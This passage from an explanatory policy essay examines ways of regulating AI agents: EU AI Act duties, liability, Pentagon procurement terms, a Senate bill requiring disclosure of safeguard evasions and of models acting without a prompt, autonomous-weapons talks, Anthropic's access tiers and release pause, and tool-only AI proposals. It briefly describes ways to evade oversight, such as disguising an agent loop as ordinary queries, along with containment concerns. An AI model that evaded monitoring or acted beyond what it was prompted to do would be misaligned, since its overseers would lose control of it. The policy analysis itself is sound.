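A third way for a vendor to escape the duties is to release a product before they start and then leave it alone. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Leaving a product unchanged would be expensive in a market where models improve every few months.

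Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A vendor breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. Developers can still build general image models, but the ban makes them responsible for an obvious misuse.

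### Liability and the difficulty of recognising agents

Liability affects how much autonomy a buyer gives an agent by changing how much the buyer pays for its errors. In the first section's example, raising the cost of an uncaught error from $50 to $500 made checking worthwhile at a tenth of the error rate. A law that makes errors more expensive therefore gives a company a reason to supervise its agent, and leaves the company free to choose how and to stop once the agent is reliable enough. A rule that always requires approval lacks this flexibility, but it may be better where a single mistake could do more damage than the company could pay for.

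Liability can also reach developers. According to Agent Liability EU, an anonymous website, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person recover damages from any company that contributed to the harm. If a small deployer goes bankrupt, its supplier may have to pay, though the victim still has to show that the supplier contributed. That gives suppliers a reason to care about what customers do with their models.

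Rules on how people use AI agents work only if someone can detect that use. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, report that several US banks cannot tell whether an AI agent entering an account is rogue or is working for the customer. A customer could evade a limit on unsupervised payments by giving an agent the account password. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help with products from large vendors, but not with an agent that someone runs at home and instructs to behave like a person.

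### Government purchasing as regulation

A government can also regulate through what it buys, by putting conditions in its contracts. This doesn't require a new law, and a supplier that dislikes a condition can decline to sell. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule has been effective as a condition of this kind. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

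So far, though, the Pentagon has used its purchasing power mainly to get fewer restrictions and newer models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warns that the Pentagon's rules may conflict with the safety limits common in commercial products, and suggests that suppliers may need a separate product for the military. That would weaken purchasing as a way to regulate the wider market, because a supplier could meet the Pentagon's terms without changing what it sells to others.

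Congress has added conditions that favor caution. Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a policy on AI security, a framework of security standards, and a team to set standards for testing models and using them ethically. These requirements conflict with the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models, since its approval process already usually takes three to six months. The Pentagon has a board that can waive requirements, but not those set by law, so conditions from Congress are much harder for the Pentagon to drop than its own.

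The same act prohibits the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon therefore loses one substitute for American models, but a private company can still download a Chinese model if American developers restrict theirs.

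In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on their security and their models' behavior. According to Vincent, the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), past evasions of safeguards, and cases where a model acted without a prompt.

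Under the bill, a company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior. Every 90 days it would have to certify that its information was still accurate. The bill also provides for voluntary guidance to suppliers.

These reports would tell the government about problems that only the developer can see, but they would not limit how general or autonomous a model may be. Because a developer often sells much the same model to everyone, information gathered for the Pentagon could also reveal risks for other customers. The easiest way to evade the bill might be to delay calling a problem "material", since the seven days start only when the company discovers that the problem is material.

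A supplier could also leave. A $200 million contract is about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could easily bear the lost revenue. Losing influence over military policy, or being labelled a security risk as Anthropic was, might matter much more. Leaving a contract would not exempt a supplier from a law that applied to every developer.

The bill is still a proposal, and parts of it are not new. Gillibrand introduced a broader one, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), in June. It has the same 72-hour and seven-day reporting periods and no cosponsors, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a bill tracker. A House amendment from the same month, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would also have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on spies and insider threats. In November, lawmakers proposed safeguards for AI agents in federal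 agencies, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Weapons whose buyers write the rules

A limit on frontier developers would do little to stop militaries from acquiring autonomous drones. Militaries have strong reasons to want them, and the software is often narrow and can come from a small company or a military workshop. Rules on these weapons have to bind the armies that use them, whose governments also negotiate the rules.

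On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

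One would expect this resistance when buyers want autonomy. A state that keeps its operators in charge may lose drones to jamming when a less scrupulous enemy would not. A state could also sign the agreement and easily evade it, since a software update might be enough to let a drone choose its own targets. An inspector may find no sign of the change.

### Restraints that developers choose

Developers can also restrict their products before any law requires it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

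These access terms are one way to handle the mixed case. Anthropic does not have to make the model worse at biology for everyone, and most customers who want help with contracts or software lose little. The terms mainly burden legitimate researchers who don't qualify or have to wait. Someone with bad intentions would have to deceive Anthropic, get past Fable's safeguards or find another capable model. However, the terms cover dangerous knowledge and skills, not autonomy, so a Fable customer can still give the model a long job and leave it unsupervised.

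Anthropic went further on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

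The release pause delays improvements for customers, who can keep using the existing models. By itself, it doesn't restrict Anthropic's own use of a new model, and AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents. The 14-day wait and the training delay do affect Anthropic's own work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

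The estimate is so small partly because other developers can carry on while Anthropic pauses. Customers who want a newer model can go to a competitor, and the VentureBeat survey on replacing models suggests that switching often takes a few weeks of engineering. Switching may not be worth that trouble during a short pause, but it probably would be during a long one. Anthropic would then lose sales that it needs to pay for its computing, so the pause will become harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

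A law could prevent rivals from taking advantage of one company's restraint. In June 2026, two members of the House released a draft federal AI law with a section on frontier AI. The consulting firm ML Strategies calls it the first comprehensive framework proposed in Congress. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another member wanted a bill to include rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Containment rules could apply inside a developer's laboratory, where conditions on customers have no effect.

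### Proposals to build only tools

Some proposals would rule out the most powerful general agents. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, sets one out in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would stop developers from building systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy, at least until they can guarantee safety, and would let them build "Tool AI" instead.

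Systems with only one of the three are the least worrying. A bidding program can act alone but does little besides bid, and AlphaGo played one game very well. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre says managing them would take major effort. He would allow, for example, general systems at human level and very capable "oracles" that answer questions on any subject but take no action.

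Aguirre argues that people should make the important decisions, and that any system with some autonomy should come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee should include a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre admits that this is very ambitious, since such proofs have worked only for short programs and simple properties.

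Aguirre also suggests combining several limited components into a more capable whole that people can monitor, which is close to Drexler's idea. But Drexler expected buyers to prefer services anyway, while Aguirre wants governments to block the alternative. If Drexler is right, buyers would lose little under Aguirre's policy. Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little", though he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer.

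That drawback has probably grown since he wrote. In 2025 Aguirre said that current systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", the podcast network TWiT reported. Companies now sell personal agents that act without a prompt and coding agents that work for hours. Aguirre's limit would not necessarily ban these agents, because it applies only when all three properties are high. But regulators would have to decide what counts as high, and people who already rely on an agent will object more to restrictions than people who have never had one.

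The usual objection is that tools turn into agents very easily, and both Gwern's argument and the early experiment with GPT-3 support it. Aguirre's oracle looks especially easy to convert because it is already intelligent and general. A user only has to connect it to some tools and write a program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

One reply is to limit the model's ability as well as its autonomy. Aguirre's proposal includes caps on computing power, and a user who adds autonomy to a weaker model gets a weaker agent. This answers the objection for small models but not for the oracle, whose value depends on being very capable.

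Another option is to keep the model on the developer's computers. The developer can then refuse requests, close accounts and watch for customers who run the model in a loop. Aguirre accepts that users can strip the safeguards from a model once they have a copy, and so wants strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly. A customer might still disguise the loop as a series of ordinary questions, but hiding a long job this way would take some effort.

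A government could also hold whoever makes the conversion responsible, much as the EU does when a deployer gives a general system a high-risk job. An established company has a lot to lose from breaking such a rule, but somebody working alone with a downloaded model has much less to lose and may be impossible to find. The tool-only policy therefore depends heavily on keeping the most capable models away from people who could run them privately, which would require cooperation from developers in every country with the computing power to train such models.
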